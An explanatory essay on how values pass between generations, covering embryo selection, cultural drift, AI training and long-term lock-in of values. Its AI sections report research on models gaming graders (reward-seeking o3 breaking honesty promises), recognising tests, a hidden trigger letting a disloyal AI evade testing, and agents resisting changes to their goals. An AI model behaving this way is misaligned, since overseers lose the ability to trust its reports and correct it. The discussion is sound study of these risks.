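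High heritability therefore doesn't determine which values a person will hold. A child with a genetic tendency towards empathy might grow up to campaign against slaughterhouses, or to defend the farmers whose livelihoods depend on them.

### Scores for personality, politics and altruism

Geneticists have better data on personality than on values. Common genetic variants account for roughly 5–9% of the variation in each of the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. A score built from those variants can explain no more than that, and existing scores explain less. Unlike scores for schooling, personality scores seem to lose little accuracy when used to compare siblings.

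For political attitudes, religiosity and altruism, direct scores are weaker or don't exist. Large genetic databases hold far more information about illness than about faith or generosity. Altruism is also hard to measure, because people who donate to charity differ in income, religion and whether anyone asked them. An R² of 0.01 is therefore more realistic for a value than 0.05, and at that level one selection would leave the couple's great-grandchildren with a gain of less than 0.03 standard deviations.

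Genetic scores for other traits do predict some political attitudes. In a study of about 300 Minnesota families, siblings with higher genetic scores for cognitive performance and education tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Parents who chose an embryo for intelligence might therefore slightly shift their child's politics without meaning to, although the direction could differ in another country or century.

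Selecting for one trait can also have side effects on others. Karavani and colleagues note that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to higher risks of autism and anorexia, and that breeding chickens and dairy cows for productivity damaged their health. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight, another embryo-selection company, found that such trade-offs are rare among diseases. Because that finding covers only diseases, we can't infer from it whether, for example, variants that favour empathy also favour anxiety.

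### What companies sell and what the law allows

Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus all sell polygenic embryo selection, according to Live Science (2026). CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offers predictions of height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence. Herasight charges couples $50,000 to assess any number of embryos, according to Lead Pakistan's *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos*. None of these products scores embryos for moral or political values.

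The number of customers is not public, but it must be small, since only about one American birth in 40 involves IVF. If every family using IVF chose among ten embryos with a score that explains 5% of the variation in concern about animals, the average among American children would rise by about 0.006 standard deviations. The society that drifts by tiny random steps typically moves further than that in a generation.

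American law does not specify which traits companies may offer to predict. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls federal oversight "fragmented and inadequate" and urges Congress to intervene. Other countries are stricter. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues reported that neither Israel nor China permitted selection for traits, and that much of Europe allowed embryo testing only when the risk of a serious medical condition was high.

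In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in law. *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing* (Mincheva, 2026), a paper for the country's fertility regulator, confirms that polygenic testing (PGT-P) is not among them. Clinics also may not use results from a foreign laboratory to choose an embryo. However, patients have obtained their embryos' DNA data and sent it to American companies. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* notes that a patient can ask for a particular embryo without giving the reason.

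The two sides disagree about whether patients have a right to their embryo data. In BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, an embryologist argues that they do, and objects that clinicians are still not allowed to help them understand the scores. The regulator replies in BioNews' *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK* that data protection law gives patients no right to embryo data they cannot lawfully use for treatment.

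Britain also bans heritable gene editing. According to Mincheva's paper, the regulator's scientific committee decided in February 2026 to discuss the subject earlier than planned so that it could respond to new research in time.

Professional bodies oppose clinical use of polygenic selection, even to avoid disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) calls the technology unproven and would allow it only in supervised research. It treats selecting for traits such as intelligence as outside reproductive medicine. ACMG, the professional body for American medical geneticists, concluded that "the practice has moved too fast with too little evidence". Individual scientists are more divided. Porneso says that many academics regarded embryo selection as something like science fiction until they learned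 that colleagues and friends were behind some of the companies.

### Would perfect copying stop values drifting?

Katja Grace argues that even if these limits disappeared and every couple could have children who shared their values exactly, a population's values would still drift, because some couples would have more children than others. Family size would matter somewhat more than it does now, since children would no longer pick up different values from people other than their parents.

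For example, if every child stayed in the strict sect described earlier, it would grow to 63% of the population in five generations, rather than 29%.

The effect could also work against the couple. Suppose 20% of couples care about animals and have 1.5 children on average, while indifferent couples have 2. If all children share their parents' values and marry like-minded partners, the share who care falls to about 16% in one generation and 1.4% in ten. If only half of the children copy their parents and the rest copy random members of the older generation, about 6% still care after ten generations. The decline is slower because some children of indifferent parents learn concern from others.

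This kind of drift requires people's values to affect how many children they have. If every couple had the same number of children, and children inherited their parents' values perfectly, each value's share of the population would stay constant. But selecting genes could not make inheritance perfect, and neither could cloning, since identical twins who grew up together can differ in how religious they are as adults.

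Grace also points out that parents may not want children who match them. They might decide that their children would be better off without their weakness for fudge and with a stronger work ethic. If most parents made similar choices, values could change very fast. Values could also change as a by-product of choices about health or intelligence. In the past, each generation started with nearly the same genes as the one before, which limited how far human nature could change. Grace worries that genetic engineering could remove this safeguard.

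At present, genetic selection would change values slowly compared with culture. If every couple in a country had ten embryos and chose the one with the highest genetic score for work ethic, using a score that explains 5% of the variation in that trait, the average work ethic would rise by about 0.24 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a shift of 1.2 standard deviations would take five generations, whereas American attitudes to same-sex marriage moved that far in 26 years. Grace's concern about speed therefore depends on much better scores, many edits at once, or several rounds of selection in a laboratory. Even at the present rate, though, the genetic steps would all go in the same direction, unlike random drift, and each would be over twenty times as large as the drifting society's typical step.

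### Would people become more alike?

Parents could make the next generation more alike if they all selected for the same traits. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that embryo-screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Under that pressure, parents who would have been happy with a dreamy child might still choose a diligent one. Companies could add to the effect by combining many predictions into one ranking. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes Genomic Prediction's "embryo health score", which does this for diseases. If most couples used the same ranking, the weight the company gave each trait would influence a whole generation.

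Genetic selection could make people less alike if parents wanted different things. *The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay on what the law should let parents choose, proposes strong protection for parents' right to pass on their own traits, which tends to preserve differences, and for their right to move a child towards the median, which reduces them. The proposal would let parents choose to have a child so disagreeable that only one person in 40 is more so, but would allow a ban on extreme combinations of traits that make psychopathy likely. That level of disagreeableness is about 2 standard deviations from the average, far beyond what current embryo selection could achieve for parents of average temperament.

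The effect on variety depends on how parents' aims differ. Suppose every couple has ten embryos and a 5% score for concern about animals.

| What couples choose | Change in the average | Change in the variance among children |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the highest scorer | Up 0.24 standard deviations | Down about 1.6% |
| Half take the highest scorer and half the lowest | None | Up about 4% |

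When every couple chooses the highest-scoring embryo, the population's average shifts but people remain almost as varied as before. The score explains only 5% of the variation, so variance would fall by only 5% even if every child had the same score. When some couples choose the highest-scoring embryo and others the lowest, the two groups of children differ by 0.49 standard deviations on average. If each group married only within itself and kept making the same choices, the gap would reach about 1.5 standard deviations in three generations, though marriage between the groups would shrink it.

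Losing variety could be harmful even if each parent's choice was good for their own child. Anomaly gives the example of an enhancement that makes a child immune to a disease such as tuberculosis. Each child would benefit, but everyone might be better off if immune systems remained varied. Something similar could happen with temperament. An agreeable child may have an easier life, but if nearly every parent in a country chose one, few people might be willing to confront neighbours about how they treat their animals.

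## Would designed minds keep the values they are given?

Parents who select an embryo can choose only among gene combinations that arose by chance. The developers of an artificial mind have more freedom. They can write down what they want it to care about, train it to care about those things, test it before anyone relies on it, and copy it exactly if they like the result. Unlike parents, they could also go back to an earlier version if its values changed, for example if the couple's AI tutor stopped caring about animals.

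In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called people's weak control over their successors a quirk of biology. Human biology is one of the most powerful technologies on Earth, but people inherited it from evolution and barely understand it. He expects people to have much more control over technologies they develop themselves.

Brain emulations would share some of these advantages. An emulation would be software that reproduces one person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. Its makers could choose whom to copy, though they could not write its values from scratch. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

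| | Child | Brain emulation | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the starting values | Genes, upbringing and chance | The choice of person to copy | Training |
| Exact copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests before it has any power | Few | Many, on copies | Many, on copies |
| Return to an earlier state | No | Yes | Yes |

Testing copies could reveal rare faults. Suppose the tutor would ignore an animal's suffering in one situation out of a thousand. If its developers tried 5,000 random situations, they would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the fault at least once. But this works only if the tutor behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

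### Entrenchment without a dictator

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill predicts that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems whose preferences someone chose. He thinks parents will probably also be able to choose their biological children's preferences once the technology is good enough. A dictator with that power would have little need for secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime.

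MacAskill thinks the power to design minds could entrench a society's norms even with nobody in charge. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people design their successors to agree with them.

Suppose all American parents after 1996 had given their children exactly their own view of same-sex marriage, and no adult had changed their mind. Support would have stayed near its 1996 level unless supporters and opponents had families of different sizes. Designing successors would stop views from changing between generations, but adults could still change their minds, as many did about same-sex marriage. On topics where adults rarely do, designing successors would prevent most of the change.

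MacAskill also expects people to gain precise control over their own beliefs and preferences, which could remove the other source. A zealot might choose to be permanently certain of a religion. Ordinary people might face social pressure to make themselves unable to hold views their neighbours detest. Some of these changes would also remove the desire to undo them, as when someone chooses both to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying.

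The couple's minority view might become even less common. If each household designed its own AI tutor, a fifth of the tutors might care about animals, but perhaps none would if three companies designed them all and each aimed to please the typical customer.

### What developers write down and what training produces

Developers have published statements of the values they want their models to have. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* traces these back to 2021, when the AI company Anthropic wanted its first assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, the company trained only for helpfulness and harmlessness, because its researchers thought other techniques would work better for honesty. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced a written "constitution" for its models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution are much longer. Developers also make small changes to a model's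 personality over time to please users, so what they are training for also changes.

These documents describe what developers aim for, but training may produce something else. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A model could score well because it aims to do the task well, or because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Researchers call the latter "reward-seeking".

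*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from cheating. A model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, conclude that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. It would then behave as its developers intended, but for the wrong reason. A tutor might likewise teach kindness to animals only because it expects a good score. It would not hold the couple's value, and a new grader could lead it to teach the opposite.

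Developers cannot detect this by watching the model when the grader rewards what they intended, because both kinds of model then behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The researchers calculated

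gap = share breaking the promise when the grader rewards completion − share breaking it when the grader rewards honesty.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the leaders.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In an early version, the shares were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. In a late version, they were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward.

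Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as RL continued. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. The researchers also tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

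The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 had different training, so both results may be right. Højmark and colleagues did not test how much safety training would have changed o3, but they cite signs of related behaviour in newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, for instance, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

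Reward-seeking might spread because working out what the grader wants can earn a reward on almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle works only on that kind. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training tasks are varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across tasks. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of tasks.

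Developers can also use RL to instil good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. OpenAI reports that the models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the improvements persisted when people tried to make the models misbehave. The result shows that developers can change a model's behaviour broadly in a direction they choose. It is weaker evidence about why the model behaves well, since a model that was only seeking reward would also score well if it recognised the tests.

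A model's reasoning can be hard to interpret. In another report, researchers at OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about tests that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were in one. Some correctly recognised a safety test but were wrong about which behaviour it rewarded.

Developers therefore have enormous influence over an AI's values but only partial control. They can reliably make an AI tutor talk kindly about animals in familiar situations, but they can't yet confirm that it would still do so if it believed nobody was grading it.

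### Would a mind keep its values as it learned?

A tutor that began with exactly the right values would still have to keep them as it learned and as its developers upgraded it. An agent with a goal usually has a reason to protect it. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes Omohundro's example of an arsonist who changes a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would go to great lengths to prevent this, because its later self would destroy what it now loves.

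The agent might still fail to keep its values. Tomasik points out that an advanced AI might be a collection of interacting parts, like an economy, with no single place where it stores its goals. Software is also easier to change than a brain. AI could therefore make values drift faster unless developers work hard to prevent it.

Even tiny risks matter if a mind modifies itself often enough. If each modification has an independent chance ε of corrupting its values, the chance that they survive n modifications is

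(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, considers a billion modifications in a row. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the values, the values would have a 37% chance of surviving them all. To raise that to 99%, the risk per modification would have to fall to about one in a hundred billion. Yudkowsky therefore favours AI that proves each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that this is feasible for systems that learn, since people often cannot understand how they work. This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake and reverses it. A saved copy of the original tutor could check the new version, but it might struggle to judge a mind more intelligent than itself.

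### How average values can change when no mind does

In *On Value Drift* (2018), Hanson considers AIs with "protected values". Their developers would keep the part that holds the values small and separate, store several copies of it, and insulate it from changes elsewhere in the system. He accepts that such AIs might suffer much less from internal drift, in which a mind's values change from within, and from cultural drift, in which a mind absorbs the changing values of those around it. But he expects average values to keep changing through influence drift, in which power moves between minds with different values, and through competition, which favours some values over others.

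Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI workers, of which half care about animals and half are indifferent. None of them ever changes its values. They are equally good at their jobs, but the caring ones refuse the 5% of jobs that would harm animals. After each round, the company drops every worker that did not finish its job and replaces it with an exact copy of one that did. If p is the share of workers that care, the share one round later is

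p′ = 0.95p / (0.95p + 1 − p).

Now suppose that the company also checks how its workers treat animals, and in each round drops 10% of the indifferent ones for cruelty.

| Share of workers that care about animals | Start | 12 rounds | 24 rounds | 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company rewards only finished jobs | 50% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| It also drops workers for cruelty | 50% | 66% | 79% | 96% |

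Grace described this effect for families that copy their values perfectly, but companies can copy and drop software much faster than families can raise children. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), people already select AI agents this way when they train and use them. A training loop can carry forward the instances whose actions earned rewards and drop the rest. Customers give their next job to an instance that completed the last one, and platforms cut off instances that break the rules. People also build practice environments in which completing the task always earns a reward, even if the builders would have disapproved of the method. Those environments resemble the first row of the table.

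*The Selfish Machine* argues for optimism about this process. The people who select AI systems can plan ahead and may prefer docile, obedient and unaggressive ones, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness. The paper accepts that the danger would be grave if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. But supervision helps animals only if the supervisors care about them. The company in the first row supervises its workers closely and still ends up with hardly any that care about animals.

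### Could owners keep their share of influence?

Christiano (2014) starts from a deliberately naive model of how power moves between values. In it, people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and they control whatever their own resources produce. If everyone invested everything, each set of values would keep its share of the world's resources for ever. The most patient investors would gradually come to own nearly everything if others spent their resources instead.

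Christiano gives four reasons why the real world does not work like this. The next generation may not share its parents' values. Most income goes to workers as wages, so someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income. Governments tax and redistribute large fortunes. Owners also die, and they struggle to find managers who want exactly what they want.

Consider the effect of wages alone. Suppose a small group that cares about animals owns 1% of the world's capital, the total doubles each generation, and everyone saves the same share of their income. Leaving aside the group's own wages, its share after one generation is

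(1% + 0.3%) / 2 = 0.65%.

Its persistence coefficient is therefore 0.65, and after three generations it owns about 0.27%.

Christiano then imagines that machines have become so cheap that human wages fall below what people need to live on. A group that owned 1% of the capital would own about 1% of the machines, and would also receive the income from their labour. The group could choose its machines' values and appoint one as a manager that never died. If machines also won political representation, and 1% of them shared the group's values, there would be no particular reason to expect redistribution to reduce the group's influence, and its persistence coefficient would rise to 1.

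Christiano found this plausible but "very far from certain". He also warned that the arrival of such machines might itself shift much of the world's influence, perhaps mostly to machines with alien values.

Tomasik replies that even if the group keeps its share on average, it might not keep it in practice. Some people will invest in the next Google and others in the next Pets.com, an internet retailer that failed. Suppose the group's 1% share is equally likely to rise or fall by half in each generation. The average stays at 1%, but after 20 generations with ten rises and ten falls, the share would be 1% × 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.06%. The average stays at 1% only because there is a small chance of enormous success. Investing in the whole world market would reduce this risk, but some investments, such as shares in very young companies, are hard to buy that way. Christiano accepts the objection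 and says his argument implies only that shares would stay constant on average.

Property rights may not last either. Tomasik notes that almost every political institution that once looked secure eventually fell, from Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. He thinks a revolution might not stop AI development, since armies might continue it, perhaps faster. People with similar values also tend to live near each other, so a war that destroys one country's wealth can reduce the influence of a whole set of values.

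Coalitions are a greater problem for Christiano's argument because, unlike good or bad luck, they can change a group's expected share of power. If 10% of the world's machines cared about animals, the other 90% might unite to stop them. Christiano conceded that this would undermine his model. Tomasik adds that rivals may unite against a leading power because it is large, or may join it.

These kinds of change would affect the couple differently. If power moves at random between minds with fixed values, helping animals' defenders now still raises their expected influence later, though nobody can tell how much they will have. If competition consistently favours indifference, a head start delays the defenders' decline but doesn't prevent it. Tomasik is most troubled by a third possibility, that the competing values themselves change. If most of today's values have disappeared in a thousand years,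 giving power to the people who hold them now may achieve little.

### Three conditions for escaping competition

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. In the AI worker example, it could forbid all companies from using workers that harm animals, so no company would lose business by refusing to use them. Such a government would have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape nearly all of the time that remained.

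Strong coordination between separate powers could achieve the same thing. In the 1970s fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries have more trouble enforcing agreements with each other. Suppose two of them agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide some disputed territory accordingly. The stronger country could then use its new land to demand the rest.

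Assadi considers whether rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties. One difficulty is that a rival could hide a flaw in the machine's software. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants had to write software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless but would have accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material.

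The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let communities ignore their competitors. Before farming peoples had good ships, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life because nobody could reach them. Communities in distant star systems might one day be equally safe.

Assadi uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

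Someone who thinks each condition has a 50% chance of being met if the others fail should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they would have to give each condition about an 80% chance. These figures leave out extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI, which would lower the overall probability. Assadi argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a good deal of confidence about the long-term future, but he does not argue for particular numbers.

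The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the conditions is met. This assumption might be wrong if competition stopped favouring some values over others.

### Would values and competitive success come apart?

A sufficiently patient and intelligent AI worker that would rather protect animals could compete just as well as those that love their work. It could foresee the risk of being outcompeted, work just as hard as its rivals, accumulate the same resources, and spend them on animals once it was safe.

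In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano discusses an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans would keep 99% of the influence in expectation, whatever they valued.

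The symmetry fails if some values make it harder to compete. The caring workers in the example could not copy their rivals without harming animals, which they want to avoid. Their best strategy might be to do harm now to prevent more later, and a mind that refused would fall behind.

Protecting its values can also slow an AI down. Tomasik expects that rival AIs may be under pressure to improve themselves quickly, even if this makes them less likely to preserve their goals. A mind that doesn't care what its successors value can skip checking their values. Suppose a careful group and a careless one start with equal resources, and checking makes the careful group fall behind by 0.1% a year. After 100 years it would still have 47.5% of their combined resources. After 1,000 years it would have 27%, and after 5,000 less than 1%. A small disadvantage therefore matters much less if one of Assadi's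 conditions soon ends the competition.

Even endless competition could lead to different outcomes, because success depends partly on what everyone else rewards. In the table of AI workers, concern for animals nearly disappeared under one company's rules and became nearly universal under another's, even though both started with the same workers. If most customers and governments already punished cruelty, a newcomer indifferent to it would do badly, and the minds that prospered would have reason to keep those rules.

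## What would it take to lock values in permanently?

AI workers that protect animals can prosper while customers and governments punish cruelty, but both may change their minds. The couple might prefer a power that could keep the rules in place forever. That power would have to stay in charge and keep the same goals.

### A singleton can change its mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

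A singleton can take forms other than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. Another is a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that once enough people follow it, everyone else has a reason to join. In a 1998 email, he had already said that a singleton could contain many independent minds.

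Holding all the power is not enough to lock in values. A world republic could ban meat and lift the ban after the next election, and its citizens could debate how to treat animals for a thousand years without any outcome becoming permanent. *AGI and lock-in* therefore specifies what an institution is stable against. For example, a government might be safe from every revolution but still let its people change the law by voting.

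A dictator could also leave the future open by giving up power or by thinking hard about what to value. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill doubts that many would. Dictators usually want to stay in power, and they don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He briefly suggested that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it stop internal challengers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue at length that, if AGI exists, an institution with no serious rival could keep almost any chosen values for millions of years. It would have to store the values in detail, correct copying errors, keep its agents faithful and prevent disruption.

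### Storing values in minds

Suppose the couple leave a written instruction to treat animals well. Three centuries later, their descendants can edit pigs to feel no pain and simulate mice on computers. The instruction doesn't settle what to do about either, and nobody can ask the couple.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing values in whole minds, which can answer new questions. If brain emulation works, the couple's descendants could ask a copy of the couple about the pigs. Otherwise, an AI could spend years discussing odd cases with the couple, keep a large record of their lives, and use it to predict what they would have said. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of having the Supreme Court interpret the American constitution.

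An emulation would preserve the couple's concern for animals, but each copy would also care about its own happiness, so copies could come into conflict. They could also change their minds, as people do. A trained AI might avoid these problems, but it would preserve whatever values training had actually given it, including any mistakes.

### Correcting copying errors

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and stray radiation or failing hardware will occasionally flip one. The simplest remedy is to keep three copies of each bit and regularly reset all three to whatever the majority shows. If each copy independently has a probability p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

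3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With three copies and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability that a majority are wrong is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100 million. The same formula describes conformist copying in a village, where a custom that few people follow soon disappears, as a rare error does here.

A commenter on *AGI and lock-in* asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden calculated this using the error rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assuming that a majority vote among copies corrects errors once a day.

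| Copies of each bit | Chance that one bit survives a billion years | Result for a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | Hardly anything survives |
| 3 | All but about 2 in 10 billion | About 2 million errors |
| 5 | All but about 1 in 100 billion billion | A 99.99% chance of no errors |

Earthquakes and careless technicians can destroy a whole store at once, so Finnveden assumes five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and replaced within a day if lost. Under these assumptions, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site is working at all times for a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

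A commenter asked whether a civilisation that devoted 96% of its storage to backups would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would need that much protection.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a majority vote cannot correct a software fault that every copy shares. Someone also has to supply electricity and replace old disks, because no error-correcting code can recover data from a disk that has lost its magnetism. The calculations therefore show that stored values can last as long as the civilisation maintaining them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their case solid, and the main objections concern cost.

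### Making agents that share the values

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials with aims of their own. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

Developers cannot yet do this reliably. In the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested, whether the model kept its promise to be honest depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. If an AI with that habit were assigned to protect animals, it could be relied on only until someone changed what the grader rewarded.

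Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution without rivals would have an easier task than today's companies. Its AIs would need only human-level ability. Without competition, they could be slow and expensive, and developers could spend years studying each one. The AIs could also disagree with the founders on details, since an AI could enforce a ban on slaughterhouses without sharing the founders' views about oysters.

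Testing alone would not be enough. A disloyal AI might wait for a signal that its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise, and misbehave only after seeing it. The institution would therefore also need tools for reading an AI's thoughts. The three think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this. They expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if developers fail to align AGI in time, but they leave open whether its values would be stable.

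### Keeping them faithful as they learn

Error correction prevents accidental changes to a mind, but not the intended changes that come from learning. If an AI kept its values in a separate file, the institution could back up that file. But human values seem to be spread among many habits and intuitions, and an AI's may be too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore assume that the values of individual AIs will sometimes drift, and look for ways to keep the institution's values from drifting as well.

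| Safeguard | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | The institution replaces an experienced AI with a saved, well-tested version | The AI's experience, and possibly serious harm if it is a being that matters morally |
| Panels of copies | Several saved copies hear the case in different ways, discuss it and vote | Many times the computing power for each decision |
| Supervision | AIs that have learned less check the work of those that have learned more | Slower work, and some good ideas that the supervisor cannot follow |
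| Limits on thought | The institution blocks arguments or research that might change values | Knowledge, and the chance to discover its own mistakes |

Resets stop small risks from adding up. Suppose an AI inspector has a one-in-a-million chance each day of acquiring a lasting fault in its values. After a thousand years, the chance that it has one is 31%. If the institution resets it every night, the chance that it has one on any given day stays at one in a million. But the inspector has to learn about every farm again each morning, so resets suit short, routine jobs. For long research projects, the institution would have to rely on supervision.

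Panels reduce random mistakes. If each of nine copies independently has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance that one argument misleads every copy, the panel will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however many copies it has. Briefing the copies differently and giving them arguments in different orders may reveal some of these shared mistakes.

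An institution could limit thought to different degrees. It might avoid one troublesome argument, using simple AIs to recognise it and keep it away from its other AIs. It might stop all philosophy, and then even incoherent values could survive because nobody would examine them. Or it might stop technological progress as well, to prevent new situations from arising. That could leave it stuck on Earth, where the ageing sun will kill all complex life in one to two billion years.

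Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that locking in some values might require limits on thought. For example, if careful reflection leads every mind to the same view of animals, an institution can keep a different view forever only if it stops reflecting.

Tomasik worries that an AI might not store its goals in any single place, and the same problem applies to whole societies. If a society's values depend on the balance between its many AIs, resetting each one would not restore that balance. One answer is to put a single saved mind in charge of interpreting the values and have all the other AIs follow it. This could work for an institution that began that way, but in a society of independent AIs, someone would first have to gain power over all the rest.

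His doubts about self-improvement are harder to answer, because a saved mind may not understand a much more intelligent successor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest improving AIs in small steps and having several slightly less capable minds check the new AI, using more computing power on each decision than it did. No one knows whether many weaker minds can reliably check a stronger one. The institution could avoid the problem by never improving its AIs, but it would miss whatever better ones might have discovered.

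Tomasik also gives a reason to think values could eventually stabilise. A civilisation whose values drift might some day reach a state in which it preserves them, just as a golf ball that rolls around a course for long enough may fall into a hole and stay there unless something knocks it out. But he expects so much drift before then that the preserved values could be almost completely alien to people today.

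### Arguments that fool every guardian

A commenter on *AGI and lock-in* describes a failure that could get past all these safeguards. A civilisation is committed to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much from the same resources. The new design actually produces something other than pleasure, but the argument convinces the AIs because they all share a weakness in their reasoning. Their values haven't changed, so a check on their loyalty would find nothing wrong.

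Guardians of animal welfare could make a similar mistake. They might accept a clever argument that pigs are happiest in small, dark pens and, out of sincere concern, move every pig on Earth into pens like these.

Finnveden broadly agrees that this is an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking. Such a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different AIs review each argument. Another option, which he calls a bad idea, is to be "unreasonably conservative" by giving most of its AIs narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything that resembles ethics.

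The commenter doubts that a civilisation could stop philosophy without stopping technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. The commenter also thinks that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than what would be lost, and that if the only way to lock in values sacrificed 99% of what the future could be worth, that would be the most important thing to know about it.

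Finnveden's best guess is that a competent civilisation trying to get things right would probably succeed, given unlimited time and open minds. He is more pessimistic about civilisations that are strongly attached to their current views, and these seem the most likely to want lock-in.

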